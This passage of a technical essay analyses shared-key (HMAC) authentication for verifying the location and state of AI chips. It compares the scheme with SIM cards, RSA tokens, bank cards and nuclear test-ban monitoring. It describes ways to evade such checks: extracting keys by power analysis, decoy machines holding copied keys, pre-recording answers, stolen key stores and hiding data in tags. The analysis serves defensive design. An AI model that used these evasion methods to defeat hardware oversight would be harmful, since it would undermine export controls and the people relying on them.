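5. The inspectors forward T to the agency, which compares it with its own value.

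Hashing the answers improves on the list of precomputed tags that an offline verifier could prepare for location checks, because a thief who copies the Brazilian file can't use it to impersonate the chips it lists. The thief would have to recover T from h, which is infeasible even for a quantum computer. Inspectors who skip a check can't invent T either, so the agency can tell that someone with the key answered, but it must trust the inspectors' report of how long the reply took.

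The hashes don't protect against the chip's owner. If the owner gets a copy of the file in January, they can send all 12 nonces to each GPU and record the answers. They can then ship the GPUs abroad and leave behind a decoy computer, which will pass every check until December. 5G's rule against batches would prevent this, because the agency would create each nonce only when the inspectors asked for it, but the inspectors would then need a connection to the agency for every check. As a compromise, the agency could send them a new batch on the morning of each round of checks.

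For attestation, where the tag also covers the chip's report, the agency could instead give the inspectors a temporary key, much as a home operator gives a visited network session keys:

K′ = HMAC(K_i, "inspection" ‖ R),

where R is a random value for that month. The inspectors would send the chip R and a nonce of their own, the chip would derive K′, and the inspectors could check a tag on any report. This is more flexible, but the inspectors, or anyone who stole K′ from them, could forge the chip's reports for that month.

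Whichever version they use, the inspectors have to trust the agency. They can't tell whether K_i is really inside a GPU or whether the agency has given a copy to a favoured company, whose decoy would pass every check. They also can't tell from the file alone whether a GPU failed because its owner cheated or because the agency supplied a false entry. The agency could make an honest data centre look guilty by sending random values instead of the correct hashes, which would make every GPU there fail. The inspectors could visit the data centre and count the GPUs.

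### Cloned cards

Attackers have twice copied SIM cards by extracting the secret key K from the card. The first attack was on COMP128, the algorithm used in most of the roughly 80 million GSM phones in 1998, according to *Cryptanalysis of the GSM Identification Algorithm* (Goldberg, 1998). Researchers reverse-engineered the secret algorithm and found that it often gave the same output for different challenges. These collisions revealed the key a piece at a time.

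In an April 1998 email to a cryptography mailing list, Goldberg described how long the attack took. It needed about 175,000 chosen challenges, and a card in a reader answered 6.25 per second, so collecting the answers took just under eight hours. A PC then finished the search in about five seconds. An attacker who wanted to return the card sooner could do so after less than seven hours, but would then need another 85 hours of computation.

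Goldberg suggested limiting the number or rate of challenges that a card would answer. A genuine subscriber who authenticated 20 times a day would take 24 years to reach 175,000. An AI chip could have a similar limit, although HMAC has no known weakness of this kind.

The clones worked alongside the originals. Briceno (1998), who took part in the same email discussion, had received reports from Europe, the United States and Asia that when both phones were switched on, an incoming call would ring one of them at random. Those networks evidently weren't checking for duplicates. Operators were also slow to replace the algorithm. Fifteen years later, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *On the Need of Physical Security for Small Embedded Devices*, extracted keys from COMP128 cards that they described as "old but still deployed."

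3G cards replaced COMP128 with better algorithms, usually MILENAGE, a published design that uses AES. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Small Tweaks do Not Help* (2015), got around it by measuring the cards' power consumption. They tested eight commercial 3G and 4G cards from several operators and manufacturers, and recovered the keys from all of them:

| Cards | Secrets on the card | Power traces | Time per card |
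|---|---|---|---|
| Three 3G cards | K and one operator constant | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Two 3G and three 4G cards | K, the same type of constant and ten further parameters | 1,000 | 60 to 80 minutes |

MILENAGE XORs each challenge with the operator's constant before encrypting it under K. The attackers don't know the constant, but they can treat the constant XORed with K as a single unknown key and recover it from the first round of AES. They can then recover K from the second round. The constant is the same on all of an operator's cards, and Liu and colleagues found that it added almost no protection.

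Requiring the network to authenticate itself didn't protect the cards either. Liu and colleagues sent random challenges with invalid MACs. The cards rejected them, but a card has to use K to check a MAC, and the researchers measured its power consumption while it did so. An unshielded AI chip that checked tags on incoming requests would have the same weakness.

None of the eight cards had any particular protection against such measurements. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their sample was typical, and they told the operators before publishing. Their 2015 Black Hat slides, *Cloning 3G/4G SIM Cards With A PC And An Oscilloscope*, show a cloned card making calls and resetting the password of a payment app. In the slides, they blame the cards' low price, which leaves little money for security testing.

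### How SIM cards differ from AI chips

Protecting the key should be easier in an AI chip than in a SIM card, since shielding it from power measurements would add little to the chip's price. But the protection would also have to be much stronger. If extracting a key from a GPU took ten minutes, one laboratory setup could extract the keys from 1,000 GPUs in a week.

A mobile operator can replace a stolen key by posting the subscriber a new SIM card. A GPU's fused key can't be replaced this way. Putting the key on a removable card would solve this problem but defeat location checks, because a smuggler could plug the card into a decoy and ship the GPU without it. Richardson notes that SIMs now also come in virtual form. A GPU could likewise receive a new key over the network, but it would need some other permanent key to show that it was the right GPU.

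Mobile subscribers have good reason to look after their SIM card and report a theft, because they want the network to recognise them and may have to pay for a clone's calls. *A Practical Guide to Differential Power Analysis of USIM Cards* (2018), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, assumes that the attacker steals the victim's phone and that the card's PIN is switched off or easy to guess. A GPU smuggler already owns the GPU, can measure it for as long as they like and benefits from the clone.

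A phone also can't make ordinary calls until the network has authenticated it, whereas a GPU that needs no licence can train models for years without connecting to an outside server.

The hardest difference to overcome is that AKA relies on a single trusted party. The 3G standard assumes that the subscriber trusts the home operator, which is reasonable when people choose their operator and can switch to another. A Brazilian data centre wouldn't get to choose who held the keys to its GPUs. 5G's home control wouldn't help, because it protects the home operator from dishonest visited networks but doesn't protect anyone from the home operator. Each operator also holds the keys of all its subscribers, which has made the industry's key stores a target. Attackers have targeted both the card maker Gemalto and the operator SK Telecom.

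## Thefts of central key stores

A thief who copies the verifier's key store gets every chip's key at once without touching a chip. Ban warns that every device with a key in a stolen database becomes untrusted. Attackers have targeted such keys at a maker of login tokens, a maker of SIM cards and a mobile operator.

### RSA's token seeds

SecurID tokens, which the security company RSA makes, display a new code about once a minute. An employee who logs in from home types the current code along with a PIN. Each token contains a secret called a seed. According to slides from Boston University, the token computes

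code = H(seed, time, serial number),

where H is a cryptographic function. The employer's server has the same seed and computes the same code. The time takes the place of a nonce, because the token has no way to receive one. The codes only look random. As Ullrich (2011), in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens*, points out, they can't be random because the server has to know what each token displays.

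RSA generated the seeds and sent each customer the ones for its tokens. It also kept copies as a convenience, in case a customer lost its seeds. The customers' own servers checked the codes, so RSA didn't need the copies for authentication.

On 17 March 2011 RSA announced that attackers had broken into its network. They got in through a phishing email. RSA didn't say exactly what they took. The Boston University slides list three possibilities: the token seeds, the source code and a master key for generating seeds. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* attributes the theft to Chinese spies. More than 40 million people used the tokens. At 128 bits each, 40 million seeds take up 640 MB, which fits on a CD.

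Eleven weeks later, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). A thief with all the seeds would still have to work out which one belonged to a particular employee. Route Fifty's *RSA confirms its tokens used in Lockheed hack* (2011) suggests that the attackers may have combined seeds with login details from phishing. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so one phished code would narrow 40 million seeds to about 40, and a second would almost always leave only one. Someone who stole the keys of AI chips wouldn't have to work out which key belonged to which chip, because each chip sends its ID with its report.

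Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. RSA offered replacements to other customers too. An analyst quoted in eWEEK's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* estimated that replacing every SecurID token would cost about $52 million, or $1.30 per token, including shipping and support. Another analyst told Dark Reading that RSA had given customers too little information to protect themselves in the meantime.

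### SIM keys on their way to operators

A SIM card maker writes a secret key into each card and sends the mobile operator a file of matching keys. On 19 February 2015, the news site The Intercept reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had hacked Gemalto, the largest SIM card maker, in 2010 and 2011 (Mok, 2015, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting*). The report relied on documents from Edward Snowden, according to DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015).

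Gemalto (2015) replied six days later that the operation "probably happened". It said the agencies had aimed to intercept keys as operators and suppliers exchanged them. In its account, the intruders reached only its office networks and couldn't have stolen keys on a massive scale, because by 2010 it already used a secure transfer system with most customers. Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* cites a follow-up in The Intercept, in which several security researchers accused the company of playing down the attack. Gemalto had spent less than a week examining break-ins that were four or five years old, so its denial deserves some caution.

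The number of stolen keys is unknown. The documents reportedly mention 300,000 keys from an operator in Somalia, but The Next Web (2015) quotes Gemalto as saying that it never sold cards to that operator or to three others on the agencies' list of twelve. If so, those keys came from another supplier, which would mean that the weakness wasn't confined to one company.

Someone who has a phone's SIM key can record its encrypted calls over the air and decrypt them without the operator noticing. Gemalto said that this would work only on 2G networks, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But 3G session keys depend on the SIM key and a challenge that the network sends unencrypted, so 3G calls would be safe only if the operator's algorithm used another secret that the thieves lacked. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many calls they decrypted, if any. Gemalto denied that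 a large theft had taken place, and its cards were not generally replaced.

A regulator's keys would be exposed in the same way while in transit from a factory in Taiwan, and intelligence agencies would be among the most likely thieves.

### SK Telecom's unencrypted keys

A mobile operator needs a subscriber's key whenever it prepares a challenge for their phone, so it can't keep the keys offline. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest operator, kept them on its home subscriber servers, which store the records the network uses to authenticate phones. According to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025), the country's privacy regulator found that the company had stored 26,144,363 SIM keys without encryption, although it knew that its rivals LG Uplus and KT had encrypted theirs, LG Uplus since 2011 and KT since 2014.

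Hackers first installed malware on an SK Telecom server on 6 August 2021. Reporting in July 2025 on a separate investigation led by the science ministry, The Asia Business Daily said that this server held unencrypted passwords for other servers. By December 2021 the hackers had reached a subscriber server. On 18 April 2025 they copied 9.82 GB of data from three subscriber servers. At 100 megabits per second, copying that much data takes 13 minutes, and copying the 160 MB list of keys for five million AI chips would take 13 seconds.

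SK Telecom had several chances to stop the hackers. In February 2022 it confirmed that they had accessed a subscriber server, but it didn't look for further malware. They also exploited an operating system flaw that could have been patched since October 2016. The company installed a vulnerable version in November 2016 and left it unpatched until the theft. The subscriber servers also didn't require a password for access to personal data.

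The theft affected 23,244,649 users. By July 2025 the ministry had found no evidence of harm from cloned SIM cards, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). The keys may still have been useful to the thieves, who had stayed in the network for more than three years. That looks more like spying than fraud, and spies would have tried to use the keys without anyone noticing.

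SK Telecom had a protection service that blocked cloned SIMs without changing the cards. Frontier Enterprise's *Nearly 27M SIM card info leaked in SK Telecom breach* reports that the service stopped criminals from using a cloned SIM in another phone. But only 50,000 customers had enrolled when the theft came to light.

On 28 April 2025, SK Telecom began replacing SIM cards for its 23 million users, and customers formed long queues outside its shops (Kan, *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in South Korean telecom data breach*, 2025). The company was fined a record 134.8 billion won, or $96.9 million (The Korea Times, *SK Telecom fined $97 mil. over April data breach*, 2025). In a press release, it promised customers discounts and extra data worth 500 billion won, waived exit fees for those who left by 14 July, and promised to spend 700 billion won on security over five years (SK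 Telecom, *SKT, 고객 신뢰 회복 위한 ‘책임과 약속’ 프로그램 발표*, 2025). The fine and the two spending promises total about $960 million, excluding the cost of new SIM cards and lost customers, though the company would have spent some of the security money anyway.

In early 2026 SK Telecom challenged the fine in court. Its security white paper, *SK텔레콤 정보보호백서* (2025), lists all four of the company's projects to encrypt SIM keys as complete by June 2026, 14 months after the theft.

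A second case shows how seriously the regulator takes the loss of such keys. In July 2026 it fined KT 54 billion won for a breach in which thieves made unauthorised payments of about 240 million won from 368 customers' accounts, but it rated that breach as less serious than SK Telecom's. An official quoted in *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억* (안, 2026) said this was because KT's breach involved only 16,647 people and no authentication data had leaked.

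### Why chips are harder to recover

RSA and SK Telecom could replace stolen keys by issuing cheap new tokens and cards, but replacing a fused key means replacing the GPU. At $37,000 per chip, the price in the smuggling deal with Russia, replacing five million chips would cost $185 billion. No regulator would do that, so regulators would need another way to identify the chips after a theft.

A stolen key store would also make cheating much easier. A smuggler could buy the keys of 1,000 GPUs as a 32-kilobyte file and load them into a decoy, instead of extracting them from the GPUs.

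The regulator might not know when the theft happened, either. The hackers who breached SK Telecom could reach a subscriber server for 40 months before the theft that investigators identified. A regulator in that position would have to doubt every tag it had accepted since the hackers first had access to the keys.

### Protecting keys in daily use

No single defence would have prevented all three thefts. RSA had kept keys it no longer needed, Gemalto's customers were receiving keys from a supplier, and SK Telecom was using its keys every day. The table shows how each defence would help a chip regulator in these situations.

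| Defence | Old copies at the factory | Keys in transit | Keys in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security module that only checks tags | No effect | No effect, unless modules at both ends encrypt the keys | Prevents copying and forgery |
| Deletion after delivery | Removes the target | No effect | Works only if the verifier stores hashed answers instead |
| Monthly keys | No effect | No effect | Limits each stolen copy to one month |
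| Spare keys, delivered and stored separately | Allow recovery | Allow recovery | Allow recovery |

A hardware security module would have prevented the hackers from copying SK Telecom's keys. To stop an intruder on the server from using the module to forge answers, the verifier can program it to check tags without ever releasing them:

1. The module picks a nonce and records it with the chip's ID.
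2. The server sends the nonce to the chip, times the reply and passes it to the module.
3. The module recomputes the tag and compares it with the chip's.
4. It outputs "pass" or "fail", with a tag of its own that covers the result, the ID and the nonce.

An intruder on the server can then only submit guesses, and guessing a 32-byte tag is practically impossible. They can't reuse an old reply, because the module chose the nonce. A separate computer that keeps the regulator's records can use the module's own tag to detect a false "pass". The intruder could still lie about how long the reply took, so location checks need several independent servers. Five million checks a day come to 58 per second, which is a light load for such a module.

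This method doesn't work for usage licences based on shared keys, because the authority has to send the tags to the chips. The module can at least count the licences it issues and stop issuing them if the number is suspiciously high.

Encrypting the key database without such a module gives less protection, because a server that decrypts keys all day must have access to the decryption key. LG Uplus' *LG유플러스-ICTK, 고객이 안심하는 양자보안 만든다* (2025) describes a plan to derive an encryption key from a PUF in the operator's key-management server. This would help against someone who stole a disk or a backup, but an intruder who controlled the running server could have it decrypt the data.

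The verifier should keep a backup of the keys in a second module and could split the copy between several parties.

### Deleting keys after delivery

If RSA had erased each customer's seeds after delivering them, a thief would have found only the seeds of tokens RSA hadn't yet shipped. A chip factory could likewise erase each batch of keys once the regulator confirmed receipt. It would also have to erase any master key that produced them. The regulator couldn't be sure that no copy remained, but a thief could steal far fewer keys from an honest factory.

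The regulator could avoid storing the keys by using the hashed answers described earlier for foreign inspectors. At the factory, a security module would generate 1,826 nonces for each chip, enough for daily checks for five years, and compute the hash of the correct tag for each nonce. It would then erase the key, leaving the only copy inside the chip. For five million chips, the nonces and hashes would take up 584 GB.

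The regulator would have to keep this file secret, like the inspectors' file, because owners who obtained it could record their GPUs' answers in advance. But a thief without access to the GPUs would gain nothing from it. The method suits location checks better than attestation, because nobody at the factory can predict what firmware a chip will run five years later.

### Monthly keys and spare keys

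A regulator that needs more flexibility could keep the permanent device keys in an offline vault and give its online server a new set of keys each month:

K_{i,m} = HMAC(K_i, "month" ‖ m),

where K_i is the key of chip i and m is the number of the month. Each request would include m, so the chip could compute the same key. A thief who copied the online keys in June couldn't use them in July. Hackers who stayed in the network for years, as SK Telecom's did, could copy each new set. Once the regulator had removed them, though, it would only have to wait for the next month or issue a new set early.

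If keys were stolen from the vault, each chip would need a spare key to replace the exposed one. Four 256-bit keys take at least 1,024 fuses per chip, and the four lists of keys for five million chips take up 640 MB in total. Each list should be generated independently at random or from its own master key, and the lists should travel by different routes and stay in different vaults, because otherwise one theft could expose them all.

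For location checks and attestation, switching to a spare key is simple. Each request specifies which key the chip should use, and after a theft the regulator stops accepting tags made with the stolen key. Nothing inside the chip has to change, so the owner can't block the switch.

Licences are harder to protect with spare keys because the chip itself has to stop accepting the stolen key. An owner who has bought forged licences will block any order to switch keys, so the chip would have to retire each key automatically, for instance after a fixed number of licences. Spare keys also give little protection against an owner who extracts keys from the chip, since the same equipment could probably extract all four.

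### Re-keying in the field

A chip with rewritable key memory could receive any number of new keys over the network. But if the verifier encrypts a new key under the stolen one, a thief who records the message can decrypt it. Agreeing on the new key with ML-KEM would stop a thief who only listened, but the verifier still couldn't tell whether it was talking to the GPU or to a decoy that had the stolen key. The decoy could pose as the GPU and ask for a new key, and the verifier would then accept the decoy and reject the real chip.

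Safe re-keying therefore requires either a spare key that the thief doesn't have or a visit to the GPU. If each team of inspectors could re-key 500 GPUs a day, 100 teams would need 100 days to re-key five million. They would also have to find all the GPUs and persuade every owner to let them in.

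## Why a shared-key proof convinces only the key holder

Even if nobody ever steals a key, the verifier can forge the answers of every chip it checks. A MAC therefore lacks non-repudiation, the property that a third party can tell who produced a message, so that the producer can't credibly deny it. The argument has four steps:

1. Checking a tag takes the secret key.
2. Anyone with the key can also compute the correct tag for any message.
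3. HMAC always gives the same tag for the same key and message, so a tag that the verifier makes is identical to the chip's.
4. An outsider who sees a message and its tag therefore can't tell which of the two made it.

Giving the outsider the key doesn't help, because a tag forged by the verifier would also pass the outsider's check.

The tag is worth only as much as the outsider's trust in the verifier. Suppose that a regulator shows a court a tag as proof that a chip answered. By Bayes' rule, and leaving stolen keys aside,

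odds after = odds before × 1/q,

where q is the probability that the regulator would produce a tag if the chip had not answered. A court that puts q at one in ten would go from even odds to 10 to 1. A rival government that is sure the regulator would cheat sets q to 1 and learns nothing, however long the key is.

### A dispute over one GPU

Suppose that a regulator's server in Hong Kong gets a correct answer from a GPU after 3 milliseconds. The GPU must be within 450 kilometres, an area that covers southern China and the sea. The owner, a Malaysian cloud company, denies that the GPU ever left Malaysia. An inspector finds it in Malaysia a month later, but the company could have moved it back by then. The regulator fines the company, which appeals to a court. The next table shows what the GPU's answer can prove.

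| Claim | With a MAC | With a signature |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Only a key holder can check | Anyone can check |
| The regulator didn't make the answer | No proof | Proof, if only the chip had the private key |
| The reply took 3 milliseconds | Regulator's word | Regulator's word |
| The answer came from the GPU and not from a copied key | No proof | No proof |

A signature would not let the regulator prove how quickly the GPU replied. A dishonest official could send the nonce to the GPU in Malaysia, receive a genuine signature and write "3 milliseconds" in the log. To prove the timing, the regulator needs measurements from servers that other organisations run.

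With a MAC, the company can also claim that an official forged the answer, or that a thief did after breaking into the key store. After the theft at SK Telecom, a court might take the claim of theft seriously. The weakness can also hurt an honest owner. If the company has saved a year of tags that its GPU sent to a server in Singapore, only the regulator can confirm that they are correct, and it may refuse.

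This limitation matters when someone other than the key holder must be convinced, as when a regulator wants a court to uphold a penalty, one government accuses another of breaking a treaty, or a company wants an outside auditor to confirm that it followed the rules. A regulator acting on its own checks can still rely on them, because it knows whether it forged a tag. If a check fails, it can send an inspector or examine the owner's next export licence more closely without persuading anyone else.

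### Bank cards in court

Courts sometimes accept evidence that only the key holder could have checked. A chip-and-PIN bank card shares a secret key with the bank and uses it to compute a MAC for each withdrawal. In 2007 Alain Job sued the British bank Halifax over eight withdrawals, totalling £2,100, made from his account in 2006. Job said he had always had the card and had told nobody the PIN.

Halifax produced printouts of its logs, which recorded that the cash machines had communicated with the card's chip. It could not produce the MACs, because it had deleted them after 180 days even though the dispute had begun. Its witness also said that the bank could not generate the card's key. An outside expert therefore could not check the MACs by recomputing them.

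The judge still found for the bank in 2009, on the balance of probabilities. Nobody had shown that criminals could defeat such cards at cash machines, and there was no sign of a fault in the bank's systems. The circumstances also counted against Job. The machines were near his home, he had used both before, and the withdrawals stopped before he reported them. But the judge warned that another court might hold the deleted records against a bank.

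A chip regulator might win in the same way in its own country's courts, especially if it also had shipping records or invoices. But a court may trust the system too much. Steven Murdoch, the expert on Job's side, had tested two cards that a bank customer received in the post and found them identical, so a key can end up in two places without any attack. Murdoch and Ross Anderson later argued in a paper that the card protocol "does not produce adequate evidence for resolving disputes" (abstract in Schneier (2014), *Dispute Resolution Systems for Security Protocols*).

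A regulator could at least keep its tags and let others check them. If it used monthly keys, it could give the court's expert the key for the relevant month without exposing the device key or any other chip. The expert could then confirm that the tags in the log were correct, but not determine who made them.

A counter that nobody can turn back would add some independent evidence. The GPU could count the tags it computes, as bank cards count their transactions. If the regulator's log held 413 tags and the GPU's counter stood at 412, at least one tag would have come from elsewhere. The count wouldn't show whether the regulator, a thief or the owner's decoy had made it. A careful forger at the regulator could also delete a genuine tag to make the totals match.

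### Seismometers under a test ban

Rival governments rarely have a court that both of them trust. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, spent nearly two decades on this problem for a nuclear test ban under which each country would host the other's seismometers near its test sites. Gustavus Simmons's 1988 account, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumes that both sides will cheat if they can. The monitoring country needs to know that the host hasn't altered the data. The host needs protection against forged evidence of a test. Third parties, whom either side may ask to judge an accusation, need to know that neither side has forged anything.

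The host also wanted to read everything that left its territory, in case the instrument was spying. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes why this was a problem with a shared key. The instrument encrypted each message together with information the monitor expected, and the monitor accepted the message if it found that information after decryption. If the host had the key in advance, it could send false data from a quiet day while it tested a bomb. Without the key, it couldn't read the messages it was passing on. The compromise was to give the host each key just after the message was sent, so the host had to trust the monitor until then. With public-key cryptography, the host could have the decryption key from the start without being able to forge messages.

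HMAC avoids part of this dilemma because it leaves the report readable, but the owner of a GPU still can't check the 32-byte tag. Simmons showed that a transmitter can hide a message in the authentication bits by giving up some of the protection they provide. A malicious chip could fill half of each tag with encrypted secrets and still have 16 bytes for authentication. At one tag a day, it could leak 29 kilobytes over five years, which is plenty for passwords and encryption keys but far too little for a model's weights.

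Signatures can hide messages too. Each ECDSA signature depends on a number k that the chip is supposed to pick at random. A verifier who secretly knew the chip's private key d could recover

k = (z + rd)/s modulo n

from the signature, so the chip could use k to carry about 48 bytes. Simmons demonstrated this for an older scheme of the same type. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a way to do it without sharing the private key. The signer tries one k after another until chosen bits of the signature spell out the message, which takes about a thousand attempts for ten bits.

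Under President Carter, the United States proposed an arms-control plan that would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, with Soviet sensors reporting only whether each silo was occupied. Ten extra bits could have identified a particular silo, which would have been enough to wreck the plan. Anderson's remedy for such leaks is a signature scheme that makes no random choices, such as RSA.

According to Anderson, the designers of the test-ban seismometers chose RSA signatures for two reasons. The two sides had no third party they both trusted, and each instrument sent about 100 million bits a day, too many for the authentication tags of the time, which used each key only once. HMAC can use the same key for many messages, so the volume of data is no longer a reason to choose signatures, but the lack of a trusted third party still is for any treaty on AI chips.

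A government could deny that even signed data was real by saying that the official who generated the key had defected and forged the data. The instrument therefore had to generate its own private key after both sides had sealed it. A shared key can't be kept only inside the chip, because the verifier needs a copy.

Simmons's 1988 account ends with what it calls a complete technical solution, a system that links two or more private authentication channels. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can make an undetectable forgery unless all the parties work together, and an outside arbiter can be persuaded that the data is genuine. For AI chips, several governments would each hold their own keys.

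The stations that monitor for nuclear tests sign their data with public-key signatures. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes stations that use ECDSA, with private keys generated inside a security token. The international data centre and the national centres of member states can all check the signatures. Draelos's earlier *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public keys for treaties with many members. If a station and all these centres shared a single secret key instead, each centre could forge the station's data. A quantum computer that could break ECDSA would also let them do this.

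### Notaries and outside witnesses

There is an international standard for non-repudiation with shared keys, ISO/IEC (2010), numbered 13888-2. It relies on a trusted third party, which usually has to be online. A scheme of this kind for AI chips could work as follows:

1. The factory gives the chip's key to a notary instead of the regulator.
2. The regulator sends the chip a nonce and forwards the report and tag to the notary.
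3. The notary checks the tag and records the result, with the date.
4. If there is a dispute, the court asks the notary.

The notary, rather than the regulator, can now forge answers. This is an improvement only if the notary has less reason to cheat than the regulator and protects its keys at least as well. A company might accept a notary in a neutral country, but a government accused of violating a treaty might suspect that its rival had bribed or hacked the notary.

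The regulator could instead keep the keys and commit to its records before any dispute arises, without revealing them. It could hash each day's five million records, hash the results in pairs, and repeat this until a single 32-byte value remained, which it would publish. To prove later that a record was among them, it would show the record and 23 hashes (736 bytes). This prevents the regulator from inventing evidence after a dispute starts, but it could still have invented the record on the day it was hashed.

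Outsiders provide better protection if they also ask the questions:

1. A university's server picks a nonce, sends it to the GPU and times the reply.
2. The server gives the regulator the nonce and the GPU's ID but keeps the tag to itself.
3. The regulator computes the tag and sends it to the server.
4. The server compares the two tags and publishes the result.

If the tags match, someone near the server had the key and answered before the regulator could have seen the nonce. The university can also vouch for the timing, which a signature alone can't prove. A court would still have to trust that the university was honest and that the regulator hadn't hidden a decoy with a copy of the key near the server. Several servers in different countries would make both kinds of cheating harder, because the regulator would need more accomplices or a decoy in the right place.

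### Releasing the key later

Another remedy is to keep the key secret until the tag is on record. TESLA, a protocol for broadcasts that Adrian Perrig, Ran Canetti and two colleagues published in 2000, works this way. The sender tags each message with a key that nobody else has yet, then releases the key after a delay. Receivers accept a message only if it arrived before the key's release, when only the sender could have made the tag.

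Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has authenticated its navigation messages since July 2025. If every receiver contained the same secret key, anyone who extracted it could broadcast false positions. The satellites instead send each message's authentication tag first and the key needed to check it about 30 seconds later. Each receiver needs a clock accurate enough to reject messages tagged with a key that is already public. Galileo also uses ECDSA signatures to show that the keys are its own, and a quantum computer could forge those signatures.

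An AI chip could avoid elliptic curves by using a chain of hashes. For 1,826 daily checks, it would pick a random key K₁₈₂₆ and compute

K_{j−1} = SHA-256(K_j)

repeatedly until it reached K₀. The factory would publish K₀ for each chip. Check number j would then go as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns a report with a tag made with K_j.
2. A public log records the nonce, the report and the tag.
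3. The chip releases K_j.
4. Anyone can hash K_j, confirm that the result is K_{j−1}, which is already public, and check the tag.

Nobody can compute K_j from K_{j−1}, so the regulator couldn't have forged the tag before step 3. The list of K₀ values is as large as a list of device keys, but it doesn't have to be secret. Location checks still work because the tag can be checked after the reply has been timed.

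Anyone could make the same tag after step 3, so the order of events is the only evidence that the chip made it, and a court has to trust the log for that order. The chip also has to keep K_j secret until the log has recorded the tag. An owner who tricked the chip into releasing its keys early, for instance by giving it a false date, could load them into a decoy. The chip could wait for a receipt from the log, authenticated with another shared key, but a dishonest log operator could then issue receipts early to collect the keys. Hash-based signatures don't need a log to establish this order.

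### Sealed checking hardware

The security module that checks tags without releasing them could invalidate the second step of the argument, that anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If a chip's key existed only in the chip and in such modules, the regulator could check tags but not forge them. A court or a rival government could repeat the check with its own module.

Outsiders then have to trust whoever built the modules. The test-ban designers considered having one side build several devices and the other take some apart. If the regulator built ten modules and rigged one, and the other side chose nine at random to dismantle, the rigged module would escape inspection one time in ten. Inspection only helps if the inspector can recognise a rigged module, which is much harder with modern chips than with a seismometer.

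Taking modules apart also wouldn't show whether the factory had kept a list of the keys it loaded into them, so both sides would have to watch the loading, and the chips would have to receive their keys at the same time. Each additional module would be another target for theft. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a sealed monitor that destroys its private key if it detects tampering. A checking module could protect its shared keys the same way.

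### When the owner benefits from denial

Non-repudiation can harm an honest owner by making it easier to prove that leaked information is genuine. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Mail servers sign outgoing messages to help stop spam, and outsiders used those signatures to confirm that some of the stolen emails were genuine. The cryptographer Matthew Green later urged Google to publish its old signing keys, so that thieves could no longer prove that stolen emails were real.

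Attestation reports could reveal where an AI company keeps its GPUs, how many it has and how hard they are working. If the chips signed the reports, a thief who copied the regulator's files could prove to a competitor that the reports were real, whereas with MACs the competitor would have to trust the thief. The benefit is modest, because people often believe leaked documents without cryptographic proof. A regulator that wants to protect chip owners should also encrypt the files.

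Some signatures are deniable by design. *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* (Mukhortova and Afonin) discusses designated-verifier signatures for nuclear test inspectors, whom an inspected country might try to blackmail. Only a chosen verifier can check such a signature, and it doesn't convince anyone else because that verifier could have made it too. Another version lets a group, such as the treaty organisation and the inspected country, check the data.

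For most inspections, Mukhortova and Afonin recommend HMAC for large volumes of routine data and ordinary signatures for critical evidence. A chip regulator could similarly use MACs for daily checks and request a signed report only when preparing an accusation. The request would have to look like any other until the chip answered, because an owner who recognised it could disconnect the GPU.

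## Dividing the keys among rival governments

When two governments distrust each other, neither will accept a key store that the other controls. They could still use secret keys if they divided the keys, an arrangement called split custody. Suppose the United States, China and Switzerland all want to check the same five million chips, and the United States and China suspect each other of wanting to forge evidence. The table compares four ways of dividing the keys. In the second and third, any two governments can act together.

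| Arrangement | Who can check a chip | Who can forge its answers | Who can block a check | What two governments gain by colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each government | Each government alone | Each government, but it fools only itself | No other government | Nothing against the third |
| One key store split into shares | Any two | Any two, and anyone who kept a rebuilt key | The other two, by refusing to help | Every key |
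| Tags computed jointly | Any two | Any two | The other two, by refusing to help | They can fool the third |
| A jointly guarded facility | Any government it serves | Whoever controls the machines inside | The host country | Possibly a copy of every key |

### A separate key for each government

In the simplest arrangement, each chip contains three keys, and each government has a copy of a different one. Every morning each government publishes a new nonce. The chip combines the three nonces with its report and computes three tags on the result, one with each key. The United States can check only the tag made with its own key. It could forge that tag, but the forgery would fool nobody else. Even if China and Switzerland pooled their keys, they couldn't make a tag that the United States would accept. None of the other arrangements protects a government against all the other governments at once.

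No government can convince another with its own tag, but if the United States accuses China of moving a chip, an outsider can ask Switzerland to check the tag made with the Swiss key. Suppose the outsider thinks that each government would confirm a false answer one time in ten, independently of the other. If both confirm the answer, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 100. If the outsider thinks that Switzerland would say whatever the United States wanted, the odds rise by a factor of only 10. Simmons's proposal to link several private channels relies on the same idea. If the accusation were true, China could confirm it privately with its own tag and still deny it in public.

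Giving three governments separate 256-bit keys takes 768 fuses per chip, and the three tags take 96 bytes. Someone who steals one government's keys can fool only that government, though an owner who extracts the keys from a chip will probably get all three. A country that joins the agreement later can't check chips already in use unless they contain spare keys.

### Splitting one key into shares

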